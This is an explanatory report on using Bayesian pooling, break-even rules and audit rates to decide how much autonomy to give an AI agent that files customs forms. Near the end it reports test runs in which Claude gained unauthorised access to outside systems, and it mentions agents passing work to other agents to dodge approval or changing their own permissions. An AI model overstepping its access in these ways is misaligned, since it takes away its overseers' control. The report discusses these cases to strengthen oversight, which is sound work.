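The first line is the ordinary hierarchical model, with m and s estimated from the families together. The second line estimates the family's reliability without using data from the others. How likely a family is to belong with the others is usually unknown, so π is commonly set at 0.5. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* that the data then update this probability, raising it for a family that resembles the others and lowering it for one that doesn't.

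The calculation is short if we keep the company's pool fixed at Beta(19.2, 2.2) and use a flat Beta(1, 1) as the alternative. Suppose the agent gets 7 of its 12 customs forms right. The pool gave that result a probability of 1.5%. The flat prior gave it 1 in 13, or 7.7%, as it does every count from 0 to 12. With even prior odds, the probability that customs forms belong to the pool is

1.5 / (1.5 + 7.7) ≈ 16%.

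The estimate averages the two answers using this probability. The pool's answer is 78.4% and the flat prior's is 8/14, or 57.1%, so

0.16 × 78.4% + 0.84 × 57.1% ≈ 61%.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts had a probability of 35% under the pool and 7.7% under the flat prior, so the probability that the task belongs to the family rises to 82%. The pool and the flat prior give almost the same estimate of reliability (93.4% and 92.9%), so the combined estimate stays at about 93%. The 5% lower bound drops only from 85% to 84%.

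| Successes in 12 | Probability of belonging to the pool | Ordinary pooled estimate | EXNEX estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 11 | 80% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 71% | 87.3% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 55% | 84.4% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| 7 | 16% | 78.4% | 60.6% |

A bad record changes the probability of belonging a lot, but a mediocre one hardly changes it. Nine successes leave it close to where it started. In their 2023 comparison of methods for basket trials, Daniells and colleagues similarly say that the updated probability is not sensitive enough to how alike the groups are.

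The prior odds matter in doubtful cases. If the company had started with four-to-one odds in favour of the pool, the estimate for 7 out of 12 would be 66% instead of 61%. The choice of alternative matters too. Neuenschwander suggests a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, centred on a plausible guess ρ, with variance 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ). This distribution carries about as much information as a single run, so the family's own results quickly outweigh it.

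EXNEX can also have more than one pool. In *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, Wojciekowski reruns a design with one pool centred on a 10% response rate and another on 30%. The design gives each group of patients a 25% chance of belonging to each pool and a 50% chance of standing alone. A company whose agent does very well on some families and badly on others could also use two pools, though it would need more than five families to estimate them.

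### What the protection costs

EXNEX reduces how much the pool helps a family that belongs in it. Daniells and colleagues' 2023 simulations, which drew response rates at random, measured this reduction.

| Method | Effective drug detected | Useless drug passed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 81.5% | 2.3% |
| EXNEX | 86.0% | 3.2% |
| Hierarchical model | 87.5% | 5.0% |

Compared with the hierarchical model, EXNEX's detection rate was 1.5 points lower, but it removed about two-thirds of the extra errors. This is a good trade when wrongly trusting a family does much more harm than an unnecessary review. However, when the drug worked in four baskets and not in the fifth, EXNEX still wrongly passed the fifth 16.1% of the time, against a target of 10%.

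Daniells and colleagues reduced that figure to 11.2% with a modified version that sets each basket's π from how closely its results match the others'. The strictest setting lets a basket borrow only if its observed response rate is identical to another's. Rates can match exactly when every basket has 13 patients, but a family with 12 runs will rarely match one with 200, so the company would need a looser rule. Daniells and colleagues also tested a method that averages over many possible groupings of the baskets. It passed a useless drug 4.5% of the time, almost as often as the hierarchical model, so averaging over groupings does not replace letting a family leave the pool.

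Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, report the same trade-off in trials that measure both benefit and harm. The hierarchical model had the most power when the six patient groups were alike but did poorly when they differed widely. Their models based on EXNEX were more robust across that range.

The drawback of EXNEX can be much larger near a decision threshold. Suppose the company promoted any new family with an estimate of at least 90% after 12 runs. Ordinary pooling would require 11 successes, while EXNEX would require all 12. A family with a true rate of 75% would pass 16% of the time under pooling and 3% under EXNEX, but a family with a true rate of 95% would pass 88% of the time under pooling and only 54% under EXNEX. These differences are large because the estimate after 11 successes is just above 90% under pooling and just below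 it under EXNEX, so a company should simulate its rule before adopting it.

### Adding a group to a running trial

A new task family joins an existing pool, much as a new basket is sometimes added to a cancer trial already under way. The vemurafenib trial created two new baskets from its "all other" group once enough patients with the relevant diseases had enrolled. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing*, simulated four existing baskets of 24 patients each and a new one of 14. They treated the drug as ineffective at a 20% response rate and effective at 40%.

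When the drug worked only in the new basket, analysing that basket separately detected the effect 65% of the time. Using EXNEX to borrow from the four baskets where the drug did not work reduced detection to 53.8%. Borrowing improved detection in the new basket when the drug worked in all five. The researchers conclude that no single approach is best, and that analysing the new basket separately is safer when it may differ from the rest.

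The trading company faces the opposite risk, since its old families are good and the new one may be bad. The usual standard of proof is set by assuming that the drug is useless in every basket. In the simulation that matches the company's case, a drug that was useless in the new basket still met that standard there nearly 30% of the time, against a target of 10%. Daniells and colleagues instead set the standard so that errors averaged 10% over several scenarios, including some with effective baskets. This raised the required probability that the drug worked in the new basket from 84% to 90% and lowered the error rate to about 13%.

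The company already knows that its agent does well on the five old families, so it can simulate a poor new family alongside five good ones and set its standard for that case alone. It has no reason to average over scenarios in which the agent is bad at everything.

### Capping the pull of the pool

Efron and Morris proposed a more direct remedy in 1972, which they called limited translation. It uses the pooled estimate but limits its distance from the family's own rate to D standard errors, where the analyst chooses D.

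In the baseball example, pooling cut Roberto Clemente's average from 0.400 to 0.294, although he was known to be an exceptional hitter. One standard error for 45 at-bats is 0.066, so capping the shift at one standard error (D = 1) keeps his estimate from falling below 0.334. His average over the rest of the season was 0.346. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, this cap loses only about 10% of the overall improvement from pooling.

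Efron and Morris also calculated that, in the worst case, pooling could raise the expected squared error for one player to 4.60 times that of the raw average. A somewhat tighter cap reduced this to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the error reduction from pooling. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) uses a similar limit in machine learning to control the largest error on any one task.

A cap also keeps estimates close to records that are extreme only by luck. Thurman Munson hit 0.178 in his first 45 at-bats and 0.316 afterwards. Every method made its largest error on him, and capping increased that error by keeping his estimate closer to his early average. Clemente's early average was too high and Munson's was far too low, but 45 at-bats were too few to tell which of them was the real exception.

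For the company's 12 runs, a standard error based on the pool's average noise is 8.7 percentage points. If all 12 runs succeed, pooling moves the estimate by 6.7 points, so a cap of one standard error has no effect. If 7 succeed, the cap lowers the pooled estimate from 78.4% to 67% (58.3% plus 8.7 points).

Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, get a similar result by changing the prior. With a normal distribution of true rates, every record moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, however extreme it is. A larger variance doesn't fix this, because it weakens the pull on ordinary records too. A distribution with heavier tails gives exceptional families more probability. With a double-exponential distribution, the pull levels off as records get further from the mean, much as it does under a cap. With a Cauchy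 distribution, which has even heavier tails, the pull fades away. The company could make this change by editing only the second line of its hierarchical model.

The ten new families in the earlier example allow a direct comparison. The figures are again typical errors, in percentage points, after 12 runs on each family.

| Method | Nine families at 90% | One family at 60% | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
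| Own record only | 8.7 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| Ordinary pooling | 3.1 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| EXNEX, even prior odds | 5.8 | 14.5 | 7.1 |
| Pooling capped at one standard error | 3.9 | 15.6 | 6.2 |

EXNEX nearly removes the harm to the family that does not fit, but loses about half of what pooling gained on the others. The cap gives most of the same protection, loses less of that gain, and is easier to explain to a manager. However, it produces a single number with no range around it, so a company that bases decisions on a lower bound would do better with EXNEX or a heavy-tailed prior.

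Neither method helps much with a family that is only moderately weak. If the agent's true rate on customs forms were 75% and it got 10 of the 12 right, the EXNEX estimate would be 85%. The cap wouldn't apply, so the estimate under that method would stay at 87%.

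## Turning the estimate into an autonomy level

The company's best estimate is that the agent gets 93.3% of customs forms right. Whether the company should stop reviewing them depends on what a wrong form costs and what a review costs.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a form is wrong, d the share of wrong forms that a reviewer catches, L the cost of a wrong form that goes out, and R the cost of one review. Without review, mistakes cost pL per form on average. With review, the company pays R for every form and still loses L on the mistakes the reviewer misses, which comes to R + p(1 − d)L. Dropping review is cheaper when pL is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

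p × d × L < R.

Suppose a review costs $4, a wrong form costs $50, and reviewers catch every mistake. The break-even failure rate is then 4/50, or 8%.

After 12 successes in 12 attempts, the expected failure rate on customs forms is 6.7%, which is below the limit. At that rate, mistakes on unreviewed forms would cost $3.33 per form, so dropping review would save 67 cents per form. But the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%, at which mistakes would cost about $7.50 per form. The company should drop review if it bases the decision on the expected rate and keep it if it uses the upper bound.

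Real reviewers miss some mistakes. If they catch only half, the break-even rate doubles to 16%, and customs forms pass even at the upper bound. The forms pass because the review is less useful, not because the agent is safer. The rule compares only two ways of using the agent, so a company with poor reviewers should also consider improving the reviews or giving the forms back to its clerks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing reviewers with harmless proposals that contain a material error. The system blocks these proposals before they take effect. If the company's clerks caught 18 of 20 planted errors, d would be about 0.9 and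 the limit would be 8.9%.

The rule also leaves out the cost of switching between the agent and a person. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) includes that cost in a model where each incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely. In its simulations, a policy that learned when to switch did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

### Average or upper bound

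The expected failure rate is the right basis for setting autonomy levels when losses are small and repeated. A company that sets levels for dozens of task families will be too lenient with some and too strict with others, but if its model is right, using the expected rate gives the lowest total cost. Using the bound would have clerks do checks that cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

However, this averaging works only across families, not within one. With a thousand customs forms, luck on single forms evens out, but an error in the estimated failure rate affects every form. There is about a 31% chance that the true rate is above 8%. If it is 15%, a thousand unreviewed forms will cost $7,500 in mistakes, when reviewing them would have cost $4,000. A company can accept that gamble as one of many, but if one failure could do permanent damage, later savings won't make up for it, and the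 bound is a better basis for setting autonomy.

The bound also gives some protection against a wrong model. If customs forms are much like contracts, their expected failure rate is 11.4%, which is too high to pass even when judged by the average estimate.

Reviewing another 30 forms before deciding would cost $120 but should prevent about $100 of mistakes, so waiting has a net cost of only about $20. If the company knew the true failure rate and kept review only when it was above 8%, it would save about 58 cents per form compared with dropping review now. It won't learn the exact rate from 30 more forms, but if it files a thousand forms a year, it needs only a small part of that saving to recover the $20.

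How much the company learns by waiting depends on how quickly errors surface. Mistakes on customs forms surface within days, so the company would find out about most of them without review. Without review, mistakes in contract extraction could go unnoticed for months, which is another reason to go by the bound for that task.

The customs office can also impound a shipment, so the company in the example bases its decision about customs forms on the bound. A clerk still approves each filing.

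### How many clean runs satisfy the bound

The table shows how the figures change if the agent keeps getting forms right.

| Forms, all correct | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound, with the pool | 95% upper bound, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.7% | 15% | 21% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 12% | 13% |
| 30 | 4.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| 35 | 3.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| 42 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

With the pool, the bound falls below 8% after 42 clean forms, 30 more than the company has now. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, it takes 35. Compared with the flat prior, the pool lowers the bound while the record is short but raises it from about 25 forms onwards.

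The pool counts as 21.4 extra runs, but it increases the number of new failure-free runs needed because it includes 2.2 failures, a rate of 10.4%, which is above the 8% limit. The flat prior counts as two runs with one failure. To get the bound below 8%, the total count has to reach about 63 runs if it includes 2.2 failures, but only 37 if it includes one. The pool supplies 19 more runs than the flat prior but raises the required total by 26, so the agent needs about seven more failure-free runs.

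A pool with a failure rate below the limit has the opposite effect. If the other families had failed only 4% of the time, with the same K, about a dozen clean forms would have been enough.

The higher requirement is reasonable, because an agent that fails on 10% of its other work should have to do more to show that it fails on less than 8% of customs forms. The requirement rises further if the company gives more weight to contracts, the old family most similar to customs forms.

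| Starting point | Clean forms until the average is below 8% | Clean forms until the bound is below 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 11 | 35 |
| Pool, all families equally relevant | 7 | 42 |
| Pool, weighted towards similar families | 35 | about 90 |

The company should choose a row before it counts the forms. Otherwise, whoever wants the promotion can pick the row that allows it.

A good agent will often fail to get 42 forms right in a row. One with a true success rate of 95% is well within the limit, but it has only a 12% chance of doing so. A single failure therefore shouldn't end the trial or restart the count. With one failure, the pooled bound falls below 8% after 61 forms in total.

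### What a failure costs

The $50 is the average cost of a mistake, and a record with no failures contains no information about it. Suppose a typical mistake costs $50, but one mistake in 50 leads to a seized shipment and a $5,000 loss. The average cost is then $149, and the break-even failure rate drops from 8% to 2.7%. Customs forms would no longer pass on either basis.

The company can't settle the matter from the 47 failures in its established families either. Even if none of them was very expensive, the 95% upper bound on the share of very expensive failures is about 6%. At that share, with the same $5,000 loss, the average mistake would cost about $355 and the limit would be 1.1%. Mistakes on refunds or emails are also a poor guide to what customs officers will do.

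It is clearer to give each kind of failure its own probability, detection rate and cost, and to drop review only if

p₁d₁L₁ + p₂d₂L₂ + … < R.

Reviewers may catch typing slips far more often than wrong tariff codes, so d can vary between kinds of error as much as L does. The probabilities of the expensive kinds will usually have to come from outside the agent's record, for instance from years of the clerks' filings.

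Research on driverless cars gives another reason to record the kind of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can either intervene when there is no danger or fail to intervene when there is. They show that if the records count failures without separating these two kinds, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

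### Why 99% is out of reach for a short record

If a wrong form cost $400, the break-even failure rate would be 1%. With a flat prior, the company would need 298 clean forms to bring the upper bound that low. With its pool, it would need about 490. The expected failure rate would stay above 1% until about 200 clean forms.

These counts also assume almost perfect grading. The January 2026 note from METR that called for about 300 diverse tasks per length band adds that far fewer than 1% of them can have faulty grades. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, even a perfect model scores 98%, so it appears unable to reach 99% at any task length. If the company's clerks wrongly fail one correct form in a hundred, a flawless agent has only a 5% chance of 298 clean results. The note also says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where results are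 hard to check.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had this problem, and some use conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, most of which nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few probabilities, such as the chance that the failure rate is below some value, and then takes the least favourable result given by any prior consistent with them.

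Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the shape of the prior can matter. With a flat prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they put the boundary between the upper two ranges. So most of the apparent evidence had come from the shape of the prior within the ranges.

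The company can try this on its own pool. Before any customs forms, the pool gives a 21% chance that the failure rate is 5% or lower. Suppose the company trusts that one figure and nothing else about the prior. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 5% with probability 0.21 and just above 8% otherwise. After n clean forms, its confidence that the rate is no higher than 8% is at least

0.21 × 0.95^n / (0.21 × 0.95^n + 0.79 × 0.92^n).

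After 12 forms this is 28%, compared with 69% from the full Beta prior. Reaching 95% takes about 130 clean forms instead of 42. Few companies will want to be this strict about a $50 mistake, but the gap shows how much the figure of 42 depends on the assumed shape of the pool.

A conservative prior doesn't protect against other mistakes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence in the worst case.

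A strong prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but a lot may still be required. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) discusses a driverless car whose safety target is to cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. Showing with 95% confidence that the car meets this target takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million such miles.

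They therefore suggest that the operator show only that a mishap is unlikely during the next limited period, not that the system is safe for its whole life, and extend the period as safe operation accumulates. The "confidence horizon" is their term for the amount of further operation that keeps the risk acceptable.

Suppose again that one mistake in 50 leads to a seized shipment, and that the company will accept a 5% chance of a seizure. With its present estimate, it could let the agent file about 38 forms without review before reaching that level of risk. Capping the number of unreviewed forms limits the damage if the estimate is wrong, which a permanent promotion does not do. The break-even rule still applies to those forms, so a cap alone doesn't justify dropping review.

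### Published promotion schemes

Several recent papers propose rules for giving agents more autonomy, but they treat uncertainty differently. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each skill its own level. An agent first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs that a person approves, and finally works alone under monitoring. A person must authorise every promotion. After the first step, the share of outputs that a person had to correct in the latest batch must also be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must pass it too.

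The two conditions on the correction rate use raw rates with no margin of error, and they can work poorly in small batches. Weber and Taneja don't specify the batch size or the limit, so suppose a batch is 20 forms and the limit is 5%, or one correction. An agent that steadily gets 15% of forms wrong would meet both conditions at about 15% of checks. An agent that gets only 1% wrong would also meet them at about 15% of checks, because it usually has no corrections in the earlier batch and can't improve on zero. A company using the scheme should drop the improvement condition for agents that already do well, and compare an upper bound on the correction rate with the limit.

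Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped looking for errors, and recommend planting some to check. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per comparison, with a language model as the judge. It measured output quality but did not test whether the promotion rule chose the right agents, and they acknowledge that it has no confidence intervals or significance tests.

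*Minimal Oversight* (2026) likewise insists that authorisation depend on the agent's unassisted success rate, which the company's log already keeps apart from assisted results.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. The gates between levels concern the evidence behind the agent's work, such as the share of completed tasks that were checked independently. In 45 sessions by one developer, they estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that agents marked as complete after editing, 42% had such a check. The proposed target is at least 95% for agents that build on one another's work.

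The baseline therefore has a margin of error that the gate doesn't account for. An agent with checks on 19 of 20 completed items would meet the 95% target, even though the lower bound on its true rate is about 78%. Meeting the target also doesn't mean the code works, because the prototype records whether a check ran, not whether it passed.

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that a supervisor would approve an action, based on past decisions about similar actions. The system allows the action if the probability is above an upper cut-off, blocks it if the probability is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the supervisor. Predictions based on little evidence move towards 50%, where the system asks, and a new tool with no history starts at 50%.

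Ou tested this only in simulation, with 18 tools and an artificial supervisor, and reports the variation across six runs. During validation, the system decided 68% of actions without asking the supervisor, and about 97% of those decisions were correct. Over the scored phases, it asked an average of 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had asked about every action. It could also use similar actions to decide about one it had never asked about. Ou reports that asking about the most uncertain actions taught the system no more than asking at random. One reason is that the system stopped asking about a kind of action once its confidence was high, so it missed later changes in what the supervisor would accept.

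*Hedwig* (2026) applies a similar idea in a coding agent that uses a developer's behaviour to learn when to check in. Both methods learn what people approve, which may not be what succeeds. A supervisor who approves incorrect customs forms without reading them would teach the system to let them through, so approvals can't replace graded outcomes.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a more theoretical paper, proves that in its model greater uncertainty should never lead to more delegation. It also argues that an agent's stated confidence is not enough to raise an organisation's trust. Of the three detailed schemes, only Ou's makes promotion depend on how uncertain the estimate is, but that scheme estimates approval rather than reliability.

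### Approving single actions in a trusted family

An agent can deserve trust with a task family and still need approval for some of the actions in it. To find those actions, the company can use the break-even rule to calculate how much a mistake must cost to justify a review. If a $4 review catches every mistake, then even using the expected failure rate of 6.7% instead of the upper bound, the company should send a form to a clerk whenever a mistake on it would cost more than $60. After 42 clean forms, the threshold would be about $114 using the expected rate and $50 using the upper bound. Forms with costlier mistakes may also be harder than the rest, in which case these thresholds are too high.

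Whether someone can undo an action matters as well as how much harm it could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by both. The gate first blocks forbidden actions, then automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It blocks safe actions if the categories are very coarse, but very fine categories are hard to maintain.

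*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents help scientists run computations. The agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders, but it needs approval to submit a computation or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The restriction on writing stops the agent from changing its own permission settings. No class of action has yet moved to the level where the agent acts entirely without confirmation.

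In the same way, the company could let its agent read shipping documents and save drafts of customs forms without approval, because nobody outside the company sees a draft. Submitting a form would need approval until the agent's record met the bound. Forms for hazardous goods would need approval for longer, as would any change to the agent's own access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that if an agent delegates work to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating system should maintain oversight along the whole chain. Otherwise the agent could pass the form to another agent that can submit it without approval.

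It would help if the agent itself asked at the right moments. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this by showing a model an instruction and a proposed action, then having it choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Its core is 48 pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one feature. The benchmark separates missing permission from missing facts because they need different fixes. For example, if an agent doesn't know which of two shipments a form belongs to, a clerk's general permission to file won't help.

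A company can also use signs from the run itself to choose which work to check. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a finished run succeeded by combining the results of tool checks with measures of the language model's uncertainty. The method learns how often each sign appears in successful and failed runs, then updates the odds of success with Bayes' rule. In tests across 15 environments, scores of this kind ranked runs by likely outcome best on average. In one large change of task, from household instructions in text to software engineering, the method needed about 10 to 15 graded runs of the new kind before it beat simple uncertainty scores.

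None of the company's 12 graded customs forms failed, so they contain no examples of failure. The company would have to start with a model from its other families. The evaluation also focused on ranking, so the company can use the scores to decide which forms to check first, but they may not be calibrated.

### What companies do

Surveys suggest that many companies give agents some autonomy but keep people involved. Most organisations still limited their agents' autonomy, according to a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said that their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

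VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked more directly about removing review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they "already allow certain production changes based on automated evaluation results alone" or were building systems to permit this within a year. The combined figure was 75% in July.

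Unsupervised agents are less common than the headline figure suggests. In August, 32% of organisations with agents allowed changes without human review, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom did not deploy autonomous agents, and Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the July sample as 108 enterprises. Random sampling alone would put a margin of error of roughly 13 points on the difference between the two months, so the 19-point drop is probably not just chance. But both groups were self-selected readers and panel members, and the two surveys reached different people. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying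 AI, although the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.

An earlier VentureBeat survey, reposted by Machine Learning Times, put the share at two-thirds. The repost doesn't state whether that figure includes organisations without agents, so the three figures may not be comparable.

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year. This is the share of organisations rather than agents, and a company that deploys many agents is more likely to have had such a failure.

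## Revising the level as the agent, the tasks and the evidence change

Suppose the agent gets its 42 customs forms right in a row, and the company stops approving each filing. A clerk used to grade every form but now grades only the ones the company picks for an audit. At a thousand forms a year and an audit rate of 10%, the company gets 100 graded forms a year as evidence instead of 1,000, just when mistakes can reach the customs office unchecked.

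### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Let a be the share of forms that the company audits at random and p the failure rate. Each form has a chance of a × p of being both wrong and in the audit, so the first failure turns up after an average of

1 / (a × p) forms.

If the failure rate has risen to 20% and the audit rate is 10%, the audits will find the first failure after 50 forms on average, or about two and a half weeks' work. There is a 5% chance that they find no failure in the first 148 forms, or nearly eight weeks' work.

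The company can choose an audit rate by deciding how long a delay it will accept and solving for a. The table gives the results for a rise to 20%.

| Tolerable delay | Audit rate if that is the average delay | Audit rate for a 95% chance of a failure by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 forms | 25% | 70% |
| 50 forms | 10% | 29% |
| 100 forms | 5% | 15% |
| 200 forms | 2.5% | 7% |

Smaller declines take longer to catch. If the failure rate rose only to 10%, the average delays would double. Careless auditing also adds to the delay. If clerks miss half of the mistakes in the work they audit, the effect is the same as halving the audit rate.

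Money gives another way to choose. Whatever the failure rate, the audit catches one wrong form in every 1/a, so at 10% about nine get out before the first catch. Suppose the agent gets worse about once a year. With $4 reviews, $50 mistakes and a thousand forms, the yearly cost of audits and missed mistakes is roughly

4,000a + 50(1/a − 1),

which is lowest at a = √(50/4,000), or about 11%. If the average mistake cost $149, as it would with an occasional seized shipment, the best rate would be about 19%.

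These delays apply mainly to mistakes that go unnoticed unless someone checks for them, such as a wrong tariff code that the customs office overlooks. In contract extraction, the audit may be the only way to detect mistakes for months.

An audit also covers only the runs on its list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of test runs, which found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of records, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR. In them it found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then ran a first filter over about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The company should check now and then that the number of forms in its log matches the number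 the customs office received.

### Counting old runs after an update

Runs from before an update to the agent should count for less than later runs. A power prior does this by raising the probability of the old results to the power δ, so that each old run counts as a fraction δ of a run. If the old runs include s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + δs, b + δf).

Suppose the update had come after the first 12 customs forms and the company had set δ at one half. The 12 clean runs would count as six, and the expected failure rate would rise from 6.7% to about 8.1%, above the 8% limit. A company that based its decision on the expected rate would have gone back to reviewing every form, even though the agent had not failed once.

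The pool comes from the old version too. If the company also halves the pool's 21.4 runs, the expected rate returns to 6.7%, because the company has halved both the successes and the failures. But the upper bound rises from 15% to about 19%. This treatment is more consistent, because an update makes the company less sure about the agent without giving it reason to think the agent is worse.

A fixed fraction has a drawback that shows up in long records. Half of 200 runs is still 100 runs, however different the new version may be. A version effect, like the one in Jang's model of Waymo's crashes, avoids this by letting each version shift the success rate. Let V be the variance of the shift from one version to the next, and W the noise of a single run, as before. The old success rate then misses the new one by the noise in n runs plus the shift, a total variance of W/n + V. That makes the old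 record worth

n / (1 + nV/W) new runs.

The two methods compare as follows when W is 0.09, as in the pool, and updates typically move the success rate by five percentage points (V = 0.0025).

| Old runs | Worth at a fixed half | Worth with a version effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 42 | 21 | 19 |
| 200 | 100 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 35 |

An old record can count for at most W/V, or 36 runs, however long it is, because runs of the old version don't show the effect of the update. The company needs several past updates to estimate V. Until it has them, it should guess the size of a typical shift before seeing how the new version performs.

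Either method returns the promoted agent to review. Counting the 42 clean forms as 21 raises the upper bound from 7.9% to about 12%, and the agent needs 21 more clean forms to regain its level. At a thousand forms a year, that takes about a week. An agent in a department with only 20 forms between updates would never regain it, because its record would reach the equivalent of 40 forms before each update and then fall back to 20.

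Reviewing every form straight after an update is a good idea anyway. If the new version fails on 20% of forms, a clerk who checks the first 12 has a 93% chance of finding at least one failure. If the clerk audits only 10% of forms, the new version has to process about 133 before the chance is as high. The company can also have the new version fill in the 42 old forms again, without filing them, and compare the answers. This takes little work, but it can only reveal new errors, not improvement, because the old version got all 42 right.

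### Letting old evidence fade

Some changes come without a new version number, such as revised port forms, different supplier paperwork or a shift in the mix of goods. Actuaries handle such gradual changes by giving recent years more weight. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, estimates how quickly older years should lose weight instead of leaving the rate to judgement. The method multiplies a year's weight by a factor λ for each year that passes, and fits λ together with the credibility weight and the pool's average.

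Morris tested the model on ten years of commercial car insurance results from 96 US insurers, fitting it to accident years up to 2005 and using it to predict 2006 and 2007. Its prediction error was 25% lower than the standard Bühlmann–Straub formula's, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%.

Only part of that gain can come from the fading, because the standard formula also uses one K for everyone, which fit these insurers badly. K was about 90 times larger for the big insurers than for the small ones when fitted separately. The shared K therefore gave a typical small insurer's own record a weight of 0.16, while the K fitted to small insurers implied 0.85. When Morris corrected the standard formula for K, recency and the pool average one at a time, its error came within about 2.5% of the new model's, although adding recency weights made the predictions for small insurers worse. In a second line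 of insurance, all the models did about equally well.

The best λ was 0.60 for small insurers, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.13 for large ones. A large insurer's latest year contains enough claims to be used almost on its own, whereas a small insurer needs several years to average out chance variation. By analogy, the trading company could reduce the weight of old invoice runs quickly but should keep counting old customs forms for longer. It can't estimate λ itself yet, because Morris prefers at least five past years per account and the company has only months of records.

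If the company picks the factor for discounting old forms by judgement, it has to check that audits will supply enough new evidence for the agent to keep its level. A 10% audit yields about 8.3 graded forms a month. If old forms keep 80% of their weight each month, the record settles at the equivalent of 8.3/(1 − 0.8), or about 42 forms, which is only just enough to keep the level even if the agent never fails. With a 5% audit, the record would shrink to about 21 forms, and the agent would lose its level because there was too little recent evidence. That may be the right outcome, but the company should anticipate it when setting the audit rate.

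Morris also suggests checking any credibility formula by plotting actual results against predicted ones and measuring the slope, which should be close to 1. A slope well above 1 means the formula moves estimates too far towards the pool, and a slope well below 1 means it gives short records too much weight. For the small insurers, the standard formula had a slope of 4. With five or six task families the slope would be mostly noise, so the company can leave this check until it has a few dozen.

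### When to take autonomy away

Reversing the promotion rule, so that review returns whenever the upper bound goes above 8%, would often demote good agents. After 42 clean forms, a single failure among the next 18 audited forms puts the bound back over the limit. An agent with a failure rate of 3.5%, the company's estimate at that point, has a 47% chance of at least one failure in those 18 forms. If demoted, it would earn its level back and quite possibly lose it again.

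A rule based only on the raw failure rate since promotion is also poor unless it requires a minimum number of runs. One failure in the first 12 audited forms is a rate above 8%, and the same good agent has a 35% chance of that.

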